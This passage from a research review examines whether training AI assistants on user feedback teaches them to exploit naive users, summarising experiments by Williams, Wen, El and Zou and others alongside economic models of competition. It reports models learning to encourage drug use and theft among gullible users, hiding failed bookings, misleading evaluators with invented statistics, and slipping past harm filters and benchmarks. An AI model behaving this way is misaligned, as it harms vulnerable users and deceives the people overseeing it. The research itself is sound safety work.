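| Therapy | 12, such as gambling, smoking and theft | Support for an urge the user wanted to act on | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
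| Booking | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants and events | No mention of an error | To hide that the booking tool had failed |
| Advice | 8, such as drinking and neglecting medication | A good mood after the user did something harmful | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | 4: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

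In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model praised the plan and gave advice on avoiding detection.

In the booking setting, the model concealed the failure by claiming success, suggesting that the trip might be a bad idea, or asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, which made concealment easier for the model to discover. But they also forbade giving ticket details without a successful search, so a model that invented a booking broke an explicit rule.

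The simulated users in the advice setting were unsure what to do. One, for example, wondered whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. Those who made the harmful choice reported enjoying it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They wanted to find out whether such feedback can produce harmful behavior, not to estimate how often it does.

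### When only 2% of users are naive

The idea that all users are naive is least plausible in the therapy setting, since many people with a drinking problem would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups.

Each conversation opened with a profile, presented as the assistant's memory of the user, that listed the person's age, job, problem, history, habits of thought and character traits. For naive users, Claude wrote traits implying that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. One such profile described a man who "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". For sophisticated users, it wrote traits implying independence. The model that supplied the ratings also received different instructions for each group. In the overspending scenario, a naive user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend,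 while a sophisticated user wanted it to advise against overspending.

The researchers then trained models on populations with different shares of naive users. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior among naive users while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of users. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues add that the share made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated naive users. The condition for targeting implies this result when a cue reliably identifies naive users.

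A model trained with 10% naive users gave opposite advice depending on one trait in the user's profile. In two conversations with otherwise identical profiles, a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine had been clean for three days, was exhausted and asked whether to use what he had left. When his profile said that he treated the therapist's words as absolute truth, the model told him to take the drug. When the profile said instead that he was willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family, the model urged him to find other ways to cope.

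However, the measured difference between the groups may be somewhat too large. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged how harmful each conversation was. In milder scenarios such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible, so part of the gap in those scenarios could come from the judge rather than the trained model.

Williams and colleagues argue that the number of naive users in the data probably matters more than their share. They note that a model can similarly learn about Paris even though Paris makes up a tiny part of its training text. *LLM Hypnosis* raises the similar possibility that deliberate attacks through feedback do not become harder as models and datasets grow.

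The simulation made it easy to collect enough examples. Every conversation received a rating, and every user brought up a problem that the model could exploit, so each round included dozens of naive users even when they made up only 2% of the total. In the earlier calculation for a real service, where most users leave no ratings, a hundred million relevant conversations produced only 40 useful samples.

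### When the cue does not state gullibility

A profile that calls a user gullible is an obvious cue, so the researchers tried others. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were naive.

| What distinguished naive users | Result |
|---|---|
| A liking for red instead of blue, mentioned in the profile | The model learned to exploit them faster than when the profile implied gullibility |
| No profile, but fairly clear differences in the opening message | It again learned faster |
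| No profile, and differences that were hard to detect | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
| No difference at all until the user replied | 75% of conversations with naive users were harmful, against 20% with sophisticated users |

The result for favorite colors shows that a cue can be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning at first, because it made a safety-trained model more careful.

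The last test is the closest to a conversation with a stranger, and the model made many mistakes in it. Because the two groups were equal in size, exploiting naive users could still raise average approval despite those mistakes. If the model behaved the same way when only 2% of users were naive, about 93% of its harmful replies would go to sophisticated users, who would rate them down. Further training would then have to teach it to recognize naive users more reliably or to stop exploiting anyone. The researchers also expect the two percentages to change with the share of naive users. So the experiments show that models can learn to target a 2% minority when the cue is very clear, and to target naive users from weaker cues when half the users are naive. They don't show a model learning to target a small minority from weak cues.

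### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety training into each round. They used two public datasets of human judgments, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, treating preferred answers as thumbs-up and rejected ones as thumbs-down. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but was not very effective, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. One likely reason is that the safety data did not cover the situations in which simulated users rewarded harm. A model could learn to answer ordinary safety questions well and still exploit the users it identified as naive.

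They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff of two. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the harm scale and the thumbs-down examples did not add up when the two were combined.

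In the therapy setting, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations and was rejecting almost all of them by the end. The model still became harmful by learning from the conversations that passed. Among these, slightly worse advice earned higher ratings than good advice, and the model extended that pattern to advice much worse than any example it had trained on. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough. A developer may also have to check that users don't consistently prefer the worse of two acceptable answers, which is much harder.

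In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. The model stopped falsely claiming success but began steering people away from booking. One user wanted to fly to Bali and had mentioned being worried about monkeys at the temples. When the flight search failed, the model wrote in its notes that it would talk about the monkeys and suggest other dates, without mentioning the failure. The filter had access to the failed search result and was instructed to count hiding an error as deception, but it still let many such conversations through.

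### Why standard tests showed little

A developer would normally look for this kind of harm with published tests. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether feedback on a poem or an argument becomes more positive when the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic.

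| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users naive | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users naive | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users scored about the same as the original model. The test questions contained no sign of a naive user, so they didn't trigger the harmful behavior. Mixing safety data into the training improved the scores beyond the original model's, but the model still did harm in the therapy setting. A developer relying on these tests could have concluded that the harmful model was safer than the original.

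Adding profiles of naive users to the test questions might reveal more. A reader of the post suggested checking models against each user's stored memory, and one of the researchers replied that this could be cheap enough to do regularly. This check would probably catch some but not all of the harm, and testing with very long conversations would cost more.

The researchers also looked for signs of manipulation in the model's reasoning. They gave the model trained with 10% naive users a hidden scratchpad to write in before it answered, which it had not had during training. In its notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the user's profile said that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model advised against it in only one of 20 replies. It overruled the doctors in some of its notes, and in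 a few notes from other cases it openly described how to use a person's dependence.

Anyone searching such notes for an admission of bad intent would therefore miss most of the harm. The notes may also not accurately show how the model reached its answer, especially since the instructions pressed it to keep justifying its goals.

### Larger models and the limits of simulation

Like Llama, Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), became substantially more harmful when trained on exploitable feedback. The researchers regard these increases as a lower bound because they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma-2. They ran the 2% test only with Llama, in the therapy setting, where the model gave each user a single reply. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not rise further.

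The simulated users were also much more consistent than real people. A one-line instruction set what each one wanted, so all the naive users in a scenario welcomed the same bad advice and all the sophisticated ones wanted the opposite. The profiles identified each user's group without error, so a targeted policy was bound to earn more approval. The experiment's contribution is showing that an ordinary training method finds that policy.

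Williams and colleagues respond to the criticism that their simulation is unrealistic by noting that their conclusion requires only a small fraction of real users to give exploitable feedback. This is a good reason to think the problem is possible. But whether a model learns to exploit those users also depends on how often they rate answers, how consistently they reward bad ones, and how reliably the model can identify them from their messages. The simulation made all three conditions favorable to exploitation.

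### Training that misled human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested trained models on real people, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

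The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to earlier evaluators' judgments of such arguments and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated how human evaluators checked code, and the results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans.

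They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
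|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier evaluators' judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. On the questions, they invented convincing statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own quick tests, which faulty programs now often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's but judged them less accurately.

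When Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A method that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained on exploitable feedback.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of these evaluators in the two question-answering experiments and for 90% in programming. As in the booking setting, almost everyone was naive, not just a minority, because nobody could check the work properly in the time available. The models also had no information about who would judge them, so they could not target anyone. The study is strong evidence that training can teach a model to mislead real people in general, but it does not test whether training can teach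 a model to single out a few of them.

Williams and colleagues regard these results as a conservative guide to what would happen with users, because users reveal more about themselves than evaluators do. That is reasonable about targeting, but Wen and colleagues chose difficult tasks and set short time limits, and many everyday requests are easier to check. They also did not compare evaluators of different ability to see whether less skilled people were misled more.

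### Training on real reactions and later experiments

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions comes closest to the missing test, because real users both supplied the training data and judged the resulting model. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. When a new user's share of replies with a Love reaction was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained for Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in those reactions. Meta could therefore predict whether users would like a new version before releasing it, but had no similar way to predict whether it would benefit them.

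In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their safety scores also fell, even though safety remained part of the reward.

Han and colleagues compared results by type of conversation, not by type of person. The 28% increase for the most heavily trained version meant about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. If naive users sent 2% of the prompts, they could account for the whole increase by giving hearts to an additional 1.4% of the replies they received. The increase could also have come from everyone liking the new tone slightly more. The researchers did not test whether training led the model to treat susceptible people differently based on the conversation history.

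Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with simulated customers, and it then misled real ones, which shows that an exploit learned in simulation can carry over to real people. But that study did not separate naive customers from sophisticated ones either.

Later work has trained models on simulated feedback in other ways. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of competition by training models to compete for simulated audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment that repeatedly updates a model on friendly reactions to its own answers. The simulated users praise features such as clarity or usefulness, accept refusals without objection, and never ask for anything harmful, so if a model deteriorates under this training, the cause can't be naive users rewarding bad advice.

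None of these experiments shows a model singling out naive users among real people. Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining their models would have been very costly, and possibly unethical in settings such as addiction. A company could look for such targeting by grouping users before training, for instance by whether they had approved of answers that later proved wrong. It could then compare how often the model gave bad advice to each group before and after training.

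## Whether competition between providers protects naive users

Users who dislike an assistant's advice can switch to a rival, so a provider that exploits people risks losing them. In the hotel example, competition gave customers their money back but left the hidden fees in place. An assistant trained on approval has no money to give back, so competition would have to protect users by improving the answers. In two recent models, competition can do this even if no provider shares its users' interests, as long as users can tell which provider serves them best.

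### When rivals' biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who can consult several medical assistants, each sponsored by a different drug company. The companies want patients to get the right treatment, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

Suppose there are two such companies, and their drugs are equally likely to be right for a patient. Each company scores one point when the patient gets the right drug. It also gains two points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses two when the doctor prescribes its rival's. Both companies therefore care more about sales than about patients. But averaging their scores cancels the points for sales and leaves one point for the right drug, which is exactly what the doctor wants.

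If neither assistant reveals anything useful, the doctor has to guess. Suppose the doctor always prescribes drug A, which is right half the time. Company A then scores 2.5 on average and company B scores −1.5. If company B offers an honest assistant instead, the doctor switches to it, prescribes each drug half the time and is always right. This raises company B's average score to 1. If the doctor had always prescribed drug B, company A would have gained by being honest.

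In the general model, *u* is the user's welfare and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the providers' payoffs. All of them depend on what the user does and on facts the user doesn't know. The user's interests lie within the span of the providers' interests if there are weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative, such that

*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + a constant.

Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will respond at every point in any conversation, much as releasing a trained model does. The user then evaluates the assistants and picks the one that will serve them best.

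In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own rule. Suppose the user did worse there than with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could then win the user by offering that assistant. The user's switch to it can't raise any provider's payoff, because that provider would then gain by making the offer. Since *u* is a weighted sum of those payoffs, the switch can't raise the user's welfare either, which contradicts the assumption. If the weighted sum matches *u* only to within ε, the user's welfare can fall short of what the aligned assistant would provide by at most 2ε.

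Collina and colleagues also study users who consult every assistant before acting. In one version, these users can make random mistakes, but the worse a mistake is for them, the less often they make it. Naive users err in a predictable direction, so this version doesn't cover them.

To see whether the span condition is plausible, the researchers asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated the test with up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt. The best weighted combination of the rephrased versions matched the original judgments much better than any single version did. In separate simulations of competing providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted. But rephrasing one prompt produces models with scattered errors, whereas commercial providers may share motives.

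The argument would fail if all the providers were biased in the same direction. If only company A sponsored assistants, every provider would favor drug A, and no weighted average of the providers could remove the bias. Providers that all train on user approval have this problem, because they all favor whatever pleases users at the time they rate an answer.

### Why personalization can help

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. Each provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user in a personalized market, but has to use one rule for everybody in an anonymous market, as with a model that anyone can download.

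The main condition is that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user, and that each user's welfare is a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. In a personalized market, every user then does about as well as they would with an assistant aligned to them, provided that assistant needs only information that all the providers share. This is because a provider can offer one user something better without changing what the others hear, so the earlier argument applies to each user separately.

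An anonymous market can fail under the same condition. To add numbers to the paper's example, suppose two providers know which of ten investments will pay off and two users don't. A user gets 0.9 from picking the right investment and 0.1 from leaving the money in the bank. Guessing is worth only 0.09 on average, so uninformed users leave their money in the bank. The first provider gets 0.25 if the first user picks the right investment and 0.75 if the second user leaves the money in the bank. The second provider's payoffs are the other way round.

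If both assistants reveal nothing, both users stay out and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that reveals the right investment informs both users, and its payoff falls to 0.25. So neither provider reveals it, and each user gets 0.1. If the providers can personalize, the first informs the first user, the second informs the second, and both users get 0.9.

A new user can also harm existing users in an anonymous market. In another of the paper's examples, a lone provider tells its only user the truth, and the user gets a payoff of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. The provider stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff falls to two-thirds. In a personalized market that met the original condition, existing users would keep their guarantee when a new user arrived.

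An anonymous assistant can serve everyone by first asking users who they are, since users in the model have no reason to lie. This works under the stricter condition that each provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' own welfare. The question also takes one round of the conversation, so users can lose a little if conversations are short.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers from people and language models. Demographic groups served as the users and language models as the providers. The researchers measured a group's welfare from an answer by the share of its members who chose it, and a provider's payoff by the probability its model gave to that answer. Weighted combinations of the models fitted the groups' opinions well, and the fit improved with more models, although some groups were harder to match.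 Errors were about 40% larger under the stricter condition.

These language models were not competing for users, so the test checks only whether the condition holds, not whether the outcome follows. It also assumes that a group's most popular answer is the one that serves the group best. This makes sense for matters of opinion, but when most of a group is mistaken about a fact, the test would treat the mistaken answer as the best one for them.

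The guarantee is also weaker for people who matter little to providers. Let λ be the weight of one user or group in a provider's payoff, *w* the weight of that provider's part in the user's welfare, and ε the error in describing the provider's payoff as a sum of separate parts. Even if everything else fits perfectly, the user can fall short by

2ε × *w*/λ,

added up over the relevant providers. With one such provider, *w* = 1, ε = 0.01 and a group that makes up 2% of the provider's payoff, the possible shortfall is 1. Welfare in the model runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 is enough to leave this group with no guarantee at all.

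### The curse of debiasing

A provider could also compete by teaching its rivals' customers to recognize exploitation, but Gabaix and Laibson show why this may not win any of them over. In their example, Hilton charges $80 for a $100 room and recovers the rest through extras. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras for free and warns everyone about Hilton's prices. A guest who heeds the warning can avoid Hilton's extras with $10 worth of effort, which brings the total to $90, still less than Transparent's $100.

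| Guest | Total cost to the guest, counting effort | Hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guest at Hilton | $100 | $0 |
| Educated guest at Hilton | $90 | −$20 |
| Any guest at Transparent | $100 | $0 |

The educated guest stays at Hilton. Transparent's warning has helped the guest and hurt Hilton but won Transparent no business, and Hilton has even less reason to warn its own guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It applies even if advertising is free, because the warning turns a guest who covers Hilton's costs into one on whom Hilton loses money.

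Customers may also learn from experience. In an extension of the model, naive customers start avoiding the hidden price after paying it several times. Suppose the hidden price is $20, avoiding it takes $1 worth of effort, and each customer faces the choice ten times. Without learning, hiding the price is profitable only if more than 5% of customers are naive. If naive customers learn after paying twice, the threshold rises to 25%. But new customers keep arriving, people forget what they learned, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect each hidden fee to start high and fall as people learn about it.

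The curse depends on a discount that makes educated customers want to stay. A sophisticated user of a flattering assistant gets no such discount, so an honest provider that teaches people to recognize flattery should be more likely to win them over than Transparent was.

Targeting can remove this advantage. Once users have learned to reject flattery, a rival's assistant with a targeted policy can detect this from their reactions and give them honest answers, so they have little reason to leave. The honest provider has then spent resources educating its rival's users without gaining them, and the rival continues to flatter everyone else.

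### Why bad products can stay profitable

Competition can lead firms to expose hidden prices when the product is worth buying. As in the earlier example of four banks, a firm that exposes the fees earns less per customer but can win the whole market. Firms have more reason to do this when there are many of them, because each has only a small share to lose.

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) shows that competition doesn't protect naive users from hidden fees when a product is worth less than it costs to supply. Nobody who understood the full price would buy it, so a firm that exposed the fees would earn nothing. All firms therefore keep the fees hidden, however many firms there are. This result requires a floor on the visible price, which stops firms from competing their profits away.

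A better alternative can protect the sellers of a bad product in the same way. Suppose a managed investment fund is worth $100 a year to an investor and costs $60 to run. If managed funds were the only option, a firm could expose its rivals' fees, charge up to $100 openly and earn as much as $40 per investor. But suppose there is also an index fund that is worth $100 and costs $20 to run, and competition brings its price down to $20. Investors who learn about the managed fund's fees will then pay no more than $20 for it, which is less than the $60 it costs to run. Its sellers gain nothing by explaining the fees, and they keep profiting from investors who don't know about them.

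Sellers of index funds don't gain by educating investors either if competition leaves them no profit on each sale. A seller with some market power has more to gain, and Heidhues and colleagues say that Vanguard, which specializes in such funds, may make limited attempts to educate investors. They also expect firms to put more effort into promoting the worse product because it is more profitable.

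Free assistants face a similar price floor, because a provider can't easily charge below zero. A provider whose users come for flattery has no reason to tell them about an honest assistant, since that would send them to a rival. An honest provider will try to win them over only if it expects to earn more from them than it spends on persuading them. This could happen if providers make money on each user, but fierce competition would reduce the incentive.

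### Customers who judge by anecdote

Some customers know the price of a product but draw the wrong conclusion about its quality. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) illustrates this with a version of an earlier model, "The Market for Quacks". Forecasters with no skill sell predictions about horse races. A customer recalls one past race at random and hires the cheapest forecaster who named its winner. The customer also has a free guess, and uses it instead if it named that winner. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe the same mistake in medicine, where a patient who hears of one successful treatment expects a quack's treatments to succeed in general.

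Forecasters profit by making different predictions, because each can then be the only one to get some race right. Suppose each race has ten horses with equal chances, and a correct forecast is worth $100. With ten or fewer forecasters, each names a different horse and charges the full $100. A customer wastes that money whenever they recall a race that a forecaster predicted correctly and they guessed wrong.

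| Number of forecasters | Price of a forecast | Average loss per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $45 |
| 10 | $100 | $90 |
| 15 | $50 to $100 | $67.50 |
| 20 | $0 | $0 |

Adding forecasters at first makes customers worse off, because it raises the chance that at least one forecaster correctly predicted the race a customer recalls. The price reaches zero for everyone only once there are enough forecasters for at least two to name each horse. Even then, Spiegler notes that another equilibrium with positive prices exists if forecasters can choose their predictions at random.

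In *Becoming a bad doctor*, Szech (2011) finds a similar failure when doctors differ in skill but patients rely on anecdotes. In the only equilibrium, every doctor, no matter how bad, makes a profit.

Someone who picks an assistant because it once gave a friend a lucky stock tip makes the same mistake as the customers in Spiegler's model. Competition can end those customers' losses because the forecasts they buy are worthless but harmless, so they lose only what they pay. But a free assistant may still give advice that loses a user their savings.

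### Whether users can judge what serves them

These models lead to opposite conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what customers know. In both models by Collina and colleagues, users correctly work out how well each assistant will serve them. In the other models, customers overlook a price or learn the wrong lesson from a single success.

When users can judge what providers offer, competition can help even those whom the leading provider fails. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) models providers that sell predictions to users, each of whom picks at random among the providers whose prediction is right for them. Suppose one prediction model is right for 70% of users, another is right for 60%, and both are right for 40%. If two providers both use the first model, each gets 35% of users, and 30% of users get no correct prediction. If one provider switches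 to the less accurate model, its share rises to 40%, because it is now the only provider that is right for 20% of users and it gets half of the 40% for whom both are right. The other provider's share rises to 50%, and only 10% of users get no correct prediction.

The same search for neglected customers can lead to flattery if users choose whatever pleases them. Suppose *N* equal providers all give honest warnings about risky restaurant plans, so each has 1/*N* of the users. If one of them starts encouraging everybody, it loses its sophisticated users but attracts all the naive ones, who make up a share α of the market. Its number of users rises if

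α > 1/*N*.

When 10% of users are naive and there are more than ten providers, a provider can attract more users by specializing in the naive ones, because it doesn't need the approval of the majority. In the earlier restaurant example, a single provider with one policy for everyone needed a naive share of more than 45% before encouragement raised approval. The calculation assumes that users will switch providers for an answer they like better and that providers care only about how many users they have, so it exaggerates how easily this could happen. But it shows that having more providers is not always safer.

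The argument about personalization also depends on what users try to maximize. Collina and colleagues assume that users maximize their true welfare. If users choose by approval instead, and the providers' interests span approval, then by the same proof each user will get roughly the most pleasing assistant that providers can offer. Personalization, which helped providers inform users who could judge, then helps them flatter naive users. This is why personalization can help users in these models but harm them in the earlier models of targeting.

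People who can judge a product's value may not make the effort. *Misperception and Cognition in Markets* (2022) models a customer who overvalues a product but can correct the mistake by thinking harder. Suppose a service is worth $10 per unit, the customer believes it is worth $15, and supplying *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars. The best quantity is 10 units, which cost $50 to supply and are worth $100. Correcting the mistake would take $20 worth of effort.

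Competing firms sell this customer 15 units for $112.50, which is what the units cost the firms. The units are really worth $150 to the customer, who gains $37.50 instead of a possible $50. The mistake costs the customer only $12.50, too little to make thinking the purchase through worthwhile. A monopolist could charge $225 for the same 15 units, but the customer would then lose $75, which is enough to make thinking worthwhile. To keep the customer from thinking it through, the monopolist instead sells the best quantity, 10 units, for $120, which limits the customer's loss to $20.

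The customer is still much better off with competition. But the total gain, including the firm's profit, is higher with a monopoly ($50) than with competition ($37.50). An assistant that is very useful and slightly flattering may be like the competing firms, because the flattery harms each user too little to be worth checking for.

Competition should therefore protect users best when they can easily see how well an answer served them, as with code that runs or fails. It should protect them least when results come late or users never learn what better advice would have been, as with advice about a family quarrel.

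### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou tested what happens when training rewards a model for beating a competing message. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

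For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini using short biographies, each chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of them preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' new messages for deception and other harm.

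According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% comes from imitation, which raised Llama's win rate against its original version from 50% to 56.3%, with a 5.7% rise in deception. The 14.0% comes from text feedback, which raised the win rate to 55.9%. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand.

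Even this small increase is uncertain, because it comes entirely from the first of three checks GPT-4o made of each set of pitches. In that check, GPT-4o found deception in 1.76% of the original model's pitches and 2.73% of the trained model's. In both later checks, the figure was 2.54% for both models.

Other results were clearer. The table shows some of the results for text feedback.

| Model and task | Share of wins against the original | Harm measured | Share of messages before and after |
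|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Across all the tasks and both methods, harm rose in most comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, the share of deceptive pitches by Llama trained with text feedback rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks showed a clear gap. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The results support the claim that training a model to win an audience can make it less honest, but the effect varied a lot with the model and the audience.

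The gain in persuasiveness also appeared with real people. When they were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the one from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

In one pitch, the model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention that material. The audience saw only the messages, so customers couldn't notice the invented detail. The experiment therefore assumes that customers can't judge the claims, and the theories differ on that assumption. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims. The competing messages also came from the same model, so the training included no honest rival that could win customers by exposing a lie. Because a message had to win over most of the audience, the experiment doesn't test whether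 competition leads a model to exploit a naive minority.

### Public preference rankings

Developers also compete for places in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and a high place brings publicity. The votes record only which answers visitors preferred, but many people would treat the top model as the best.

Two findings covered earlier suggest that this competition may reward misleading users. Arena voters favored agreement most strongly when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward model built from Arena votes, evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers than they had before this training.

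Even so, flattery improves a model's ranking only if it is subtle enough that most voters barely mind it. Suppose two models are equally popular and one starts to flatter. If 10% of voters are naive and now choose it 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 49% of the time, it wins 53% of votes. That puts it about 22 points ahead on the chess rating scale often used for such rankings. If the other voters choose it only 40% of the time, it wins 45% of votes and falls about 35 points behind.

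A ranking based on votes between anonymous models also gives them little opportunity to target particular users, because a new visitor arrives without a history or stored profile. The ranking can therefore reward mild flattery of everyone more easily than exploitation of a few. A good rank doesn't show how the same model treats users whose history it has. A rise in rank is hard to interpret, because a model can win more votes by becoming more useful, more flattering or both.

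## Whether sophisticated users protect naive ones

Sophisticated users can influence how an assistant treats everyone else. If it flatters everyone, users who dislike flattery can rate its answers down or leave, which lowers average approval and steers training toward better answers. They can also complain publicly, and the company may respond regardless of the ratings. But if sophisticated users benefit from the exploitation of others, they have no reason to object and may even defend it.

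### Informed customers who help others, and those who live off them

Economists have found two patterns in ordinary markets. In *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, Armstrong (2015) calls it a search externality when informed customers get everyone a better deal, and a ripoff externality when uninformed customers pay for everyone's good deal.

His main example of a search externality is a market in which only some people compare prices. Suppose two shops sell the same television, which is worth $100 to every customer and, for simplicity, costs the shops nothing to supply. A share σ of customers check both prices and buy the cheaper one, while the rest buy from a shop chosen at random. If nobody compared prices, both shops would charge $100, and if everybody did, competition would push the price to zero. When only some customers compare, each shop varies its price unpredictably, because its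 rival could undercut any fixed price.

A shop that charges $100 sells only to its half of the customers who don't compare. Every other price *p* that it sometimes charges has to earn the same profit. If *F*(*p*) is the chance that the rival charges no more than *p*, this means that

*p* × [σ(1 − *F*(*p*)) + (1 − σ)/2] = 100 × (1 − σ)/2.

Solving for *F* gives the average price that each group pays.

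| Share of customers who compare | Average price for those who compare | Average price for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $87 | $90 |
| 50% | $45 | $55 |
| 90% | $9 | $16 |

Customers who never compare prices pay much less when most others do. Adding more shops doesn't strengthen this protection. With four shops and half the customers comparing, those who compare pay about $35, but the rest pay about $65, up from $55 with fewer shops. Each shop is less likely to have the lowest price when there are more competitors, so it concentrates on customers who don't compare.

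The protection also depends on people continuing to check. If comparing prices takes $5 worth of effort, about 95% of customers will still do it, and everyone ends up paying about $10, counting the effort. If a regulator then caps the price at $25, the most anyone could save by comparing falls from about $10 to less than $3, so people stop. Both shops then charge $25, and every customer is worse off than before the cap. A partial safeguard on an assistant could backfire similarly if it led users to stop checking answers.

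British banks illustrate the ripoff externality. Armstrong reports that in 2006 about three-quarters of account holders paid no fees for unauthorized overdrafts, while 1.4 million customers paid more than £500 each. These fees supplied about 30% of the revenue from current accounts and helped keep the accounts free for everyone who stayed in credit. Heidhues and Kőszegi add that the customers who paid repeatedly had lower incomes than the rest, and that a judge called this cross-subsidy a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

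Limiting bank fees that only a minority of customers pay can raise customers' total welfare but hurt the majority. Armstrong points out that this majority has an incentive to lobby against the limit. Banks have the same incentive when they can't set the price of an account below zero, because they then keep some of the fee revenue.

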